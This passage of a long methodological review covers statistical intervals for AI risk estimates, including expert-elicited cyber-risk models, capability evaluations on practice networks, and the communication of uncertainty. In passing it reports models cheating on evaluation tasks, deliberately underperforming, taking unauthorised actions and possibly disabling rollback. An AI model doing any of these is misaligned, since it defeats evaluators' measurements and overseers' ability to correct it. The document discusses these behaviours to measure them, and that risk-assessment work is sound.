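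The fifth experiment ran on the live BBC News website, in an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%. Some readers saw a version that added "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They thought the figure less certain but trusted it, and the statisticians behind it, about as much as other readers did. The 1,531 participants had chosen to take part and already trusted the statisticians. Admitting uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of the five experiments.

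These results are reassuring for narrow ranges. The second experiment also tested ranges half as wide and twice as wide as the original, and the width hardly changed how uncertain the number seemed. But even the widest range extended only about 10 per cent above and below the estimate, and each participant saw only one range, so they had little to judge its width against.

The third experiment is more relevant to the company. Its 1,200 participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, and some of them saw a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Adding this range to the estimate reduced trust in the number by 0.10 points on the seven-point scale, which was not significant. Giving the range without the estimate significantly reduced trust, by about half a point. This could be a problem for sets of priors, which produce a range but no best estimate.

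There is still little evidence for including a best estimate with a range. The format "116,000 (±99,000)" includes one, but it also reduced trust by about half a point. In the fourth experiment, on migration, the same format had no significant effect, and van der Bles and colleagues didn't retest a range without an estimate.

In that experiment, people with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but admitting uncertainty affected their trust no more than anyone else's. This is consistent with the finding about motives, because people can trust a range equally and still disagree about which values in it are likely.

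Ranges may have an advantage once people know what happened. Hart and colleagues describe an experiment by Dieckmann's group in which participants found a range and a single number about equally credible at first, but judged the range more favourably in hindsight. A temperature can fall inside a forecast range and show that the forecaster was right, but the outcome of a single deployment can't fall inside "0.5 to 5 per cent", because the deployment either includes an unauthorised action or doesn't. The company might need hundreds of deployments to learn whether its range was accurate.

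### Whether uncertainty estimates improve choices

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc tested people's decisions as well as their opinions. In one task, described in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants played the role of managing a town's roads. Each night they received a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads or risk ice. In experiments of this kind, people without training in meteorology generally made better decisions when the forecast included a numerical estimate of its uncertainty, although the most effective format varied with the situation. Frequent forecast errors reduced both trust and the use of salt.

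*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) suggests that probabilities are useful because people differ in how much risk they will accept. Someone who knows the chance of ice can weigh it against the cost of salt. This is harder with a range, as the manager found when the company's interval included values above and below the 5 per cent at which pausing becomes worthwhile. The weather experiments are good evidence for giving a probability instead of a bare forecast, but they don't show that a range is better than a single probability.

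People can also overlook a range when they choose between options. In *Making sense of uncertainty*, Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues tested whether adding labels such as "high" or "low" confidence changed people's choices. Participants who saw only numerical ranges were more likely to choose the cheapest option, which had the most uncertainty, while those who also saw labels were more likely to choose the option with the least uncertainty. Labels draw attention to uncertainty, but they also give whoever decides where "low" begins a large influence on the choice.

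### Words and numbers

Many official bodies use phrases such as "very likely" in place of a range. The United Nations climate panel, the IPCC, publishes a table that translates its phrases into probabilities, in which "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities they thought the phrases meant. The typical answer for "very likely" was between 65 and 75 per cent. Interpretations also varied with people's existing views on climate change.

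Giving readers the translation table helped slightly, but their answers came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase in the sentence. Participants also asked for the range to be placed next to the phrase in *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*, which compared six ways of presenting uncertainty.

American intelligence agencies have a similar list of phrases. *Verbal probabilities* reports that people's readings matched the list almost perfectly for "roughly even chance" but less well for "likely" and "unlikely". People took "almost no chance" to mean a higher probability than the agencies intend, and "almost certainly" to mean a lower one.

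People are especially likely to misread the word "unlikely" when it describes rare events. Karl Halvor Teigen and colleagues showed people a chart of laptop batteries that lasted between 2.5 and 4.5 hours, then asked for an "improbable" battery life. People tended to choose 5 or 6 hours, which no battery had reached, rather than durations that had occurred 10 per cent of the time. A manager who reads that an unauthorised action is "unlikely" may similarly conclude that it won't happen. Sarah Jenkins and colleagues found that people still tended towards extreme outcomes when they read "unlikely (20% chance)", but not when they read "20% chance (unlikely)".

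### Professionals

In *Is imprecise knowledge better than conflicting expertise?* (2011), Laure Cabantous and colleagues asked American insurers to set premiums for floods, hurricanes and house fires. The insurers charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain than when it was exact. When experts gave conflicting exact figures instead of agreeing on a range, the insurers tended to charge more for floods and hurricanes but less for fires.

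In an experiment that van der Bles and colleagues review, people found experts less credible when half said aluminium was linked to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all agreed that the link was uncertain. But the effect of disagreement depends on the subject. Conflicting stories about reintroducing wolves reduced scientists' credibility, while uncertainty about the health effects of dioxin, a possible carcinogen, increased it.

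An interval's width doesn't show whether it came from disagreement or shared ignorance. Insurers and the public react differently to the two, so the company should probably state which one produced the interval.

Intelligence analysts often avoid numerical probabilities for fear that decision makers will take them too seriously. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received verbal ones, and more willing to gather further information. But using numbers in their own estimates made the professionals more overconfident. The experiments compared numbers with words, so they provide little evidence on whether to give decision makers a range or a single number.

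Asking professionals what they want gives less consistent results. Hart and colleagues describe focus groups of 39 people, including European officials, campaigners and industry representatives. The technical officials disagreed among themselves about how much detail they wanted, and a strong majority of the industry group preferred words to probabilities. Hart and colleagues warn that the groups were small, and people may not prefer the format they understand best.

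### What to put in a report

Based on the experiments, the company should put a number before any phrase such as "unlikely". A numerical range is better for trust than a sentence saying the answer could be higher or lower. The report should explain how to read the range, since people otherwise assume their own distribution.

Adding a best estimate to the range is harder to recommend. Van der Bles and colleagues favour including one, but it leads more readers to picture a bell curve. That picture is useful for many confidence intervals but misleading for a set of priors, where the middle of the range has no special status. A simple graph of a bell curve has the same drawback, although it makes readers' interpretations more consistent. If the company's lead engineer has a preferred prior, the report could give the probability it produces and label it as one engineer's view.

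The analyst might write, "Depending on which expert's assumptions we start from, the estimate is between 0.5 and 5 per cent." This wording may avoid suggesting that the true rate must lie in that range. The company could also give the union of the credible intervals, from practically 0 to 13.5 per cent, to show that the rate could fall outside it. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers understand either statement, or how they read any range for the risk from an AI system.

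There is even less evidence about ranges that widen. Burgeno, supervised by Joslyn, ran four experiments to test whether inconsistent forecasts damage trust and whether uncertainty estimates can protect it. Participants received a series of snow forecasts and decided whether to close schools. But a change in forecast from 6 inches to 2 is only a shift, while the company's interval also widened when it shifted from 2–10 per cent to 11.3–26 per cent after 6 events in 20 deployments. Readers might take such widening as a sign of honesty or conclude that the calculation has gone wrong, whether the cause is surprising data or dilation.

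Researchers could test how seeing a range widen affects people by giving everyone the same final range and showing only half of them the narrower one that came before it. Some of the people who saw both ranges could also read an explanation of why the range widened. The researchers could then compare the groups by whether people trusted the analyst, what probability they thought most likely, and whether they would let the agent run.

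## Interval updating applied to AI risk models and evaluation results

SaferAI, a research organisation, collects a range from each expert it consults about AI risk, then merges the ranges into a single distribution. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

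The risk model estimates yearly harm by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. An attempt involves several steps, such as entering the network, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights. All of them must succeed, so the model multiplies their probabilities to get the attempt's probability of success. Experts supply the numbers because there is too little data on harm directly attributable to AI. They imagine an AI model that can solve benchmark problems up to a certain difficulty, then estimate how often attackers with access to it would complete each step.

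For each estimate, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies in that range. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers, and answer again without having to agree. Nine people did this for ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight kinds of attack, a language model simulated five experts.

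### Where nine experts become one distribution

The analysts fit a distribution to each expert's answer, using a beta for probabilities and a stretched beta for quantities such as damage. At this point, each expert still has a separate model of the risk. Each run of the simulation then picks one expert at random, with equal chances, draws every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the factors. Pooling the results of all the runs turns the experts' disagreement into one mixture distribution.

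Using one expert for the whole run is sensible. Suppose one expert expects 100 attackers, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, and another expects 10 attackers, each with a 10 per cent chance. Both expect one successful attack. Averaging the number of attackers and the chance of success separately would give 55 attackers with a 5.5 per cent chance each, or about three successful attacks, which neither expert believes.

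But the mixture alone can't show whether it is wide because each expert is uncertain or because the experts disagree. For example, every expert on one hypothetical panel might think a rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.10, while on another panel half are sure it is 0.02 and half are sure it is 0.10. Both panels produce the same mixture, although more discussion might help the divided panel and would probably do little for the uncertain one.

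SaferAI's overview *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends aiming for the higher levels of Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's scale of risk analysis when the stakes are high. Level 4 is a single curve that combines all the uncertainty. Level 5 is a family of curves, and the distance between them can show how far the experts disagree.

Murray and colleagues considered Walley's imprecise probabilities and noted that they represent interval-valued beliefs cleanly but can require demanding computations. This is a fair concern for large networks with many sets of priors. Keeping nine experts separate is much easier because the simulation already draws each run from one expert, so the analysts would only need to label the runs and plot nine curves. In the ransomware study, the average of the human experts' pooled results lies above the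 middle half of the distribution, so some very high results must be pulling it up. Nine curves would show whether those results came from one expert or from most of them.

### Models that learn from data

In the cyber study, the model uses a benchmark score to choose among an expert's estimates, but it does not revise those estimates using outcomes. Several papers from 2026 propose ways to do so. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) suggests weighting each expert's estimate by the expert's confidence, as if the estimate came from a data set of a certain size. This weight is equivalent to the prior strength. An algorithm then searches for the model settings that make the field data most likely, which produces a single fitted model rather than a range.

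*CENTRY* (2026) starts with priors about the safety of an AI system's data, hardware and models, and revises them while the system operates. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) would start from the base rate of harm in a field such as medical imaging and refine it as incidents accumulate. Both begin with one prior for each quantity, but an analyst could apply the same updates to several priors. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, still lists validating and updating these models among the open questions.

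Evaluation results are easier to learn from than incidents because evaluators can run more tests. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether AI systems will succeed on benchmark questions, using a beta prior and at most 31 observed outcomes. It takes the prior mean from public results on other benchmarks and gives the prior a strength of 2, the larger of Walley's two suggested values for s.

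Their experiments provide some evidence about that choice. They tested five strengths on 79 combinations of system and benchmark, scoring each prediction by its squared distance from the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25.

| Prior strength | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 0.209 |
| 32 | 0.229 |

A prior strength of 2 did best, though only slightly better than 1, and Ergun and colleagues had used the same data while developing their method. The best strength also depends on how much the true rates vary. Benchmark success rates vary widely, so a weak prior works well. Rates of unauthorised actions may all be close to zero, in which case a stronger prior might predict better.

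The prior mean mattered much less once there were some data. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the prediction after 31 outcomes by only 0.048. Ergun and colleagues point out that this low sensitivity to the prior mean doesn't protect against an unrepresentative sample.

### Ten attempts on a practice network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can complete an attack on a practice network, known as a range. In April 2026 it reported that a model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May it reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model.

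The next table gives the probability that another attempt succeeds, both under Walley's near-ignorance model with s = 2 and under a set of hypothetical experts' priors with means from 0.02 to 0.10 and strengths from 5 to 40.

| Starting set | April: 3 of 10 | May: 6 of 10 | Pooled: 9 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walley, s = 2 | 0.25 to 0.42 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.41 to 0.50 |
| Hypothetical experts | 0.076 to 0.233 | 0.136 to 0.433 | 0.163 to 0.380 |

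The April result surprised the hypothetical experts, so their interval widened from 0.08 to 0.157. Its upper end is still below the observed 0.30.

Two experts produce the ends of that interval. The confident expert has a prior mean of 0.02 and a strength of 40, and the unsure expert has a mean of 0.10 and a strength of 5. If an analyst mixes the two priors with equal weight, the probability of success is 0.06 before the April result and 0.224 after it. The result was more than 16 times as likely under the unsure expert's prior as under the confident expert's, so the unsure expert's prior now has 94 per cent of the weight.

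The mixture has the advantage of reweighting the experts by how well they predicted the data, while the set keeps the confident expert's answer of 0.076 however badly that expert predicted. But the mixture's answer also depends on the starting weights, and would be 0.178 with nine-tenths of the weight on the confident expert. An analyst who can defend equal weights has a good case for reporting 0.224, preferably alongside the two experts' separate answers.

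### Pooling attempts by different models

Pooling all 20 attempts assumes that both checkpoints have the same success rate. Walley's pooled interval of 0.41 to 0.50 barely overlaps the April interval and meets the May interval only at an endpoint, so if the model improved, the pooled interval describes neither checkpoint well.

The separate intervals make the evidence for an improvement look stronger than it is. If both checkpoints had the same success rate and 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded, the older one would have had 3 or fewer of those successes 18 per cent of the time. With s = 2 for each checkpoint, the probability that the newer one has the higher rate is between 0.67 and 0.985. As in the newborn-treatment trial, intervals for the next outcome can be far apart even when it is uncertain which underlying rate is higher.

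Ergun and colleagues treat results as separate evidence if the testing software or reasoning settings differ, even when the model's name is the same. Older results affect only the prior, and only weakly. If the April result gave a prior mean of 0.3 with a strength of 2, the estimate after May would be 0.55.

An analyst who is unsure how relevant the April attempts are could allow every weight from 0 to 1. Walley's model then gives an interval of 0.41 to 0.67, which is wider than either interval in the table but doesn't require the analyst to decide whether the checkpoints are the same.

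None of these intervals is a forecast for the next model. If the analyst assumes only that the next model will be at least as capable as the May checkpoint, its probability of success lies between 0.50 and 1. A narrower forecast needs an assumption about the pace of improvement, and 20 attempts on one range provide little support for any particular pace. Success on a practice network is also not the same as success against a real company. SaferAI's experts have to judge how the two are related, and their disagreement should stay in the final interval.

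### When the meaning of a result is in dispute

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

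Suppose, for example, that a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds three times without cheating, succeeds three times by cheating and fails four times.

| Scoring of cheated attempts | Successes | Walley, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Leave out | 3 of 7 | 0.33 to 0.56 |
| Count as successes | 6 of 10 | 0.50 to 0.67 |

More attempts would narrow the interval in each row but wouldn't close the gap between rows. The unknown detection probability left a similar gap, which the company could reduce by staging unauthorised actions. Here, the evaluator may already know exactly which attempts involved cheating but still has to decide what the number should measure.

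Cheated attempts are failures if the question is how often the model completes the task honestly. If the question is how often it could do so if it had to, they are closer to missing observations, because a model that cheats might or might not have been able to succeed honestly. Counting them all as failures and then all as successes gives a range of 0.25 to 0.67. Leaving them out is safe only if the model cheats as often on attempts it could have completed honestly as on those it couldn't, which seems unlikely if it mainly cheats when it gets stuck.

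A risk modeller could run the model once for each scoring rule and label each result with its rule. In SaferAI's network, an analyst can also put a probability distribution on the benchmark score, but this would require assigning a probability to cheating counting as success, which has no clear meaning until somebody chooses what question the score should answer.

### Multiplying along a chain

Suppose the company wants the probability that its agent takes an unauthorised action and its rollback system fails to undo the damage. After 1 event in 20 deployments, the engineers' priors of varying strength gave a probability of 0.030 to 0.083 for an unauthorised action. If the engineers think the probability that rollback fails after such an action is 0.1 to 0.3 (an invented range), the probability of both is between 0.003 and 0.025.

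The upper end of this interval is 8.3 times the lower, compared with 2.8 and 3 times for the separate steps. These ratios multiply along a chain, so modest disagreement about each step soon becomes very large disagreement about the result. In the next table, each step has a probability between 0.50 and 0.75.

| Steps | Lowest product | Highest product | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
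| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 58 |

After ten steps, the lower and upper probabilities of success differ by only 0.055. But a risk model multiplies each by the number of attempts, so 10,000 attempts a year give a range of about 10 to 560 successful attacks. Uncertainty about the damage from each attack would widen the range of losses further.

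These bounds combine the lowest value at every step, or the highest, and sometimes nobody believes either combination. For the two experts who disagreed about the number of attackers and their chance of success, multiplying the ranges of 10 to 100 attackers and 1 to 10 per cent gives 0.1 to 10 successful attacks, although both experts expected exactly one. An analyst can avoid this by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the range.

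SaferAI's simulation draws each factor separately from the chosen expert's distributions, so a high value at one step often offsets a low value at another. How much this narrows the resulting range depends on whether the errors at different steps are related. Murray and colleagues published the team's own 90 per cent ranges for some steps of a ransomware attack without AI. These were 0.20 to 0.90 for running malicious code, 0.25 to 0.90 for gaining administrator rights, and 0.75 to 0.95 for collecting files. If the errors are unrelated, beta distributions fitted to these ranges give a 90 per cent range of roughly 0.08 to 0.58 for all three steps together.

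But if the team had misjudged how well small businesses defend themselves, all three estimates would be too high or too low together. In the extreme case where they move in perfect step, the 90 per cent range runs from the product of the lower ends, 0.04, to the product of the upper ends, 0.77. Multiplying the ends is therefore correct in that case but too cautious when the errors are unrelated.

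### Shared causes

Multiplying the probabilities of steps that share a cause can also give the wrong answer, even when every probability is known exactly. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step with probability 0.9, while the rest succeed with probability 0.1. The average success rate at each step is 0.5, and multiplying it across five steps gives 0.031. The true probability of completing all five is 0.295, over nine times higher, because almost everyone who gets through is skilled.

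When an attacker needs only one of several routes to work, assuming the successes are independent overstates the chance of success instead of understating it. With two routes, that assumption gives 0.75, but the true probability is 0.59, because unskilled attackers usually fail at both.

Multiplication is always valid if each probability is conditional on success at all the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues ask experts to condition each step on the previous one, and argue that this is enough because an attack needs every step to succeed. This works if experts take the question to mean that all the earlier steps succeeded. An expert who considers only the previous step would underestimate the later probabilities. In the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, this would give an overall probability of 0.226 for five steps instead of 0.295. SaferAI's models reduce the problem by specifying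 the type of attacker and target in advance, but attackers of one type can still differ in skill.

The company could make a similar mistake with its rollback system. Suppose the range of 0.1 to 0.3 came from routine tests rather than tests after unauthorised actions. The agent might do its damage by disabling rollback, so rollback would fail every time it was needed. If the company knows nothing about how the two failures are related, the probability of both lies between 0 and 0.083, not between 0.003 and 0.025. Testing rollback after staged unauthorised actions would supply the conditional probability that the calculation needs.

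Other links are harder to test. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing attackers who learn from their first 100 failures before trying again. Treating the attempts as independent with a constant success rate would underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. SaferAI's cyber models also don't include the possibility that more attackers will join as success becomes more likely.

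The most damaging shared cause may be the evaluation. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, every estimate that depends on its benchmark score may be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would be more influential than any other parameter if it were modeled explicitly. An analyst who leaves it out could choose the range for each step carefully, multiply the ranges together, and still report an upper bound that is too low.

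## Are interval-valued AI risk estimates more honest?

People who prefer intervals often call them more honest than single numbers, but "honest" has at least three meanings here. It could mean that an estimate shows how much the evidence leaves unknown, that outcomes could prove it wrong, or that it gives readers a true impression. An interval of 0 to 1 for the risk of an AI catastrophe does well in the first sense, but no outcome could prove it wrong. Whether it gives a true impression depends on the reader.

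### Showing what nobody knows

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues against single probabilities. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or does comparable harm.) He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side and at most four have a star, so the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would put it at 1/3, but that number alone doesn't show that half the die is hidden.

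Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. In evidence theory, C is called Belief and C + I is called Plausibility. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates C/(C + N).

He applies this to a study in which a group of sceptics put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.001, while a "concerned" group put it at 0.25. The second estimate is 250 times the first, yet both groups could have the same Belief.

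| Group | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

On these figures, the groups agree on the case for catastrophe but not on the case against it. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility. The groups' stated reasons suggest to him that their Beliefs did differ, because the concerned group gave weight to cases where more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones.

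The example also depends heavily on how Lohn turns a triplet into a probability. The concerned group's 0.25 comes entirely from the 0.2 per cent of its confidence not assigned to ignorance. If each group instead split its ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, the probabilities would be 0.25 for the sceptics and 0.50 for the concerned group, only a factor of two apart. This supports Lohn's complaint that a bare probability is hard to interpret, but it also means that his formula needs justifying.

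### Two experts and several answers

Lohn then combines the estimates of two imaginary experts who are 15 and 20 per cent confident that a catastrophe will happen. The result depends on what the analyst does with the remaining 85 and 80 per cent.

| Treatment of the remainder | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
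| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty, but each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty, but each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

In the first two rows, both rules multiply the experts' figures. The experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Plausibility rises to 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

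Neither answer seems a good summary of the two experts' views. Dempster's 0.042 is what Bayes' rule gives if both experts started from a probability of 1/2 and then found independent evidence against catastrophe. If they had both started from 0.01, their evidence would favor catastrophe, and combining it would give 0.81. Yager's range is 0.03 to 0.32. In this case, the lower end is the probability that two independent events with probabilities 0.15 and 0.20 both happen, and the upper end is the probability that at least one does, but the experts are describing the same event. An analyst who kept both experts' probabilities would report 0.15 to 0.20.

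Lohn acknowledges that having several rules that give different and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. He also warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always bounds on a probability. His more modest recommendation is easier to support. He says policymakers who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

Lohn's method combines opinions and doesn't update them on incident data. An analyst could add the data using Walley's model. With s = 2, one unauthorised action in the company's 20 deployments gives the triplet [1/22, 19/22, 2/22], whose Belief and Plausibility, 0.045 and 0.136, are Walley's bounds. But Lohn's formula, C/(C + N), then gives the observed frequency, so after 20 clean deployments it would put the probability of an unauthorised action at 0. Walley's interval of 0 to 0.091 is a much better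 report.

### Can a precise answer come from ignorance?

The statistician Ryan Martin argues that the problem lies in probability itself. In *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), he considers an analyst with no prior information about a quantity, and calls it "completely unrealistic" to expect data to give that analyst a posterior that is both precise and reliable.

His main evidence is the false confidence theorem, which Balch and colleagues proved in 2019. It applies to any method that turns data into a continuous posterior distribution. For any confidence level and any error rate below 100 per cent, there is a claim, and a true value that makes it false, for which the posterior gives the claim more than that level of confidence more often than that error rate.

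Some of these claims are contrived. For example, if p is exactly 0.05, nearly every posterior will be confident in the false claim that p is not within 0.0001 of 0.05. Martin replies that the same problem can affect ordinary claims. He simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 25 noisy points around a straight line that crosses zero at −3. A standard Bayesian analysis with a default prior frequently gave high probability to the false claim that the line crosses zero above −1.

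A Bayesian can answer that a posterior is reliable on average over the prior, so false confidence does little harm when the prior reflects real knowledge. Martin's argument is therefore aimed at people without such knowledge who use a default prior anyway. The argument also doesn't favour every interval. After 20 deployments, every posterior from the engineers' beta priors gives the contrived claim a probability above 0.99, so even the lower end of their interval shows false confidence. Martin notes that a completely vacuous set of priors stays vacuous under the generalized Bayes rule, whatever the data.

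His alternative uses no prior. For each value of p, the analyst calculates the probability of getting records that fit that value no better than the actual records do. Suppose the company has seen 20 clean deployments and wants to know whether p is at most 0.05. If p were 0.05, the records that fit no better than the actual one would be those with no events or with three or more, and their total probability is 0.43. No value above 0.05 gives a higher probability, so the upper probability that p exceeds 0.05 is 0.43, and the probability that p is at most 0.05 lies between 0.57 and 1. Walley's model with s = 2 gives 0.28 to 1, while a flat prior gives a single value of 0.66.

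Martin's interval comes with a guarantee that, if p is above 0.05, his method has at most a 5 per cent chance of assigning a lower probability above 0.95 to the false claim that p is 0.05 or less. But always answering "0 to 1" would satisfy the same guarantee, so he also requires a method to draw as much as it can from the data.

### The ends are exact too

An interval replaces one exact number with two. The engineers' priors had strengths from 5 to 40, and nobody could justify those limits over 2 and 60. Using 2 and 60 would widen the interval after 6 events in 20 deployments from 0.113–0.260 to 0.090–0.282. An analyst could put intervals around the endpoints, but those intervals would have exact endpoints too.

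The defence is that a single prior requires far more exactness, since it fixes the probability of every possible range of p. This is true of a prior reported alone, but a careful Bayesian can put a prior on the choice of prior (a hierarchical prior) and publish a table of the results. Suppose the analyst gives equal starting weight to the four corners of the engineers' set and then observes the 6 events.

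| Prior mean | Prior strength | Estimate after 6 events | Weight after 6 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.244 | 9% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 0.260 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 40 | 0.113 | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 40 | 0.167 | 35% |

The combined estimate is 0.224. The table's third column contains both ends of the interval, so the table includes all the information in the interval. As with the earlier mixture of two experts' priors, the starting weights are arbitrary, but here they have little effect on the estimate. The prior that produces the lower end predicted the data worst. Giving it nine-tenths of the starting weight and splitting the rest equally among the other priors lowers the estimate only to 0.207.

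Before any data, the same change of weights would have cut the estimate from 0.06 to 0.025. When data can distinguish between the priors, a hierarchical prior with its table seems at least as honest about ignorance as an interval. The combined estimate mostly reflects the chosen weights when there are no data, as with human extinction, or when the available kind of data could not settle the question, as with an unknown detection probability. In those cases the interval has the better claim to honesty, although a Bayesian who publishes the whole table is nearly as honest.

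### Checking an estimate against outcomes

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a series of interval forecasts as calibrated if the number of events that occur is at least the sum of the lower probabilities and at most the sum of the upper ones. If the company forecasts 0.005 to 0.05 for each of its next 1,000 deployments, its forecasts are calibrated if anywhere from 5 to 50 unauthorised actions occur. Forecasts of 0 to 1 for every deployment would always be calibrated under this definition.

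A single posterior is also harder to refute than its mean suggests. The company's original posterior has a mean of 0.025, or 25 expected events in the next 1,000 deployments, but any count from about 1 to 90 would be consistent with its 95 per cent credible interval. Anyone comparing the two forms of report should test the whole posterior, not just its mean.

A wide interval can still fail a test. *Imprecise probability trees* (2008) treats a forecaster's limits as prices at which she should accept bets. If N such bets lose, on average, a fraction x of the largest possible loss, then her upper probability for losses at least that large is at most e^(−N·x²/4). If her upper limit is 0.05 and 200 events occur in 1,000 deployments, this bound is about 0.002, which is strong evidence against her limit. But the bound is crude. With 100 events it is about 0.5, although an exact calculation at her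 upper limit gives a probability below one in a billion for at least that many events.

Rewarding forecasters is harder than testing them. For single probabilities, a proper scoring rule gives people their best expected score when they report what they believe, and a strictly proper rule gives them a worse expected score for any other report. The squared-distance score that Ergun and colleagues used for benchmark predictions is strictly proper.

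Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) extend the definition of a proper scoring rule to sets of probabilities in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*. A rule is proper if the truthful report's expected score is at least as high as any other report's under every probability in the forecaster's set. It is strictly proper if the truthful report's expected score is also higher under at least one of those probabilities. They prove that no strictly proper rule exists, and that a proper rule must give every forecast the same score.

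Suppose one engineer believes that the probability of an event is exactly 0.03, while another's belief covers everything from 0 to 1. If a scoring rule gives the first engineer no reason to misreport, then at a probability of 0.03, reporting 0.03 must have at least as good an expected score as reporting the full range. If it gives the second engineer no reason to misreport, the full range must have at least as good an expected score as 0.03 at every probability from 0 to 1. The two reports therefore have equal expected scores at 0.03. Plotted against the probability, each expected score is a straight line, and two straight lines that meet at 0.03 without crossing must be the same line. The precise engineer therefore gets the same expected score as the one who offered no information.

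Singh and colleagues also find a way around this result by involving the person who will use the forecast. Suppose a manager acts on a weighted average of the interval's two ends and pays the forecaster a share of whatever the decision earns. If the forecaster knows the weights are equal, reporting the midpoint, 0.0275, earns as much as reporting 0.005 to 0.05. If the manager instead draws the weights at random after receiving the report, from a distribution that covers all possible weights, both ends matter and truthful reporting is strictly best.

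The proof assumes that the forecaster knows this distribution and judges her own uncertain prospects by the same weights. It also assumes that the manager's choice depends on the exact probability, but the company's manager can only run the agent or pause it, and would do the same at 0.06 as at 0.30. The scheme gives rewards only after the outcome is observed, so it can't reward anyone for an honest forecast of extinction.

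Single forecasts of rare events aren't much easier to score than intervals. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports less than 1 per cent. They estimate that telling the two apart would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the squared score. Intervals don't help, because an upper end that is far too high never fails the calibration test. A track record can therefore test a single posterior more easily than an interval when events are ordinary, but it can barely test either when they are extremely rare.

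### What a reader takes from it

An interval can describe ignorance accurately and still mislead, because readers tend to assume their own distribution within it. Lohn considers it an advantage that people already use the words "belief" and "plausibility", but their familiar meanings could lead people to misread the figures. A minister who hears that extinction has a Plausibility of 0.9985 may well be alarmed, although the figure mainly reflects that the experts know almost nothing. The Belief of 0.0005 from the same triplet sounds reassuring.

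Single numbers are also easy to misread. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower.

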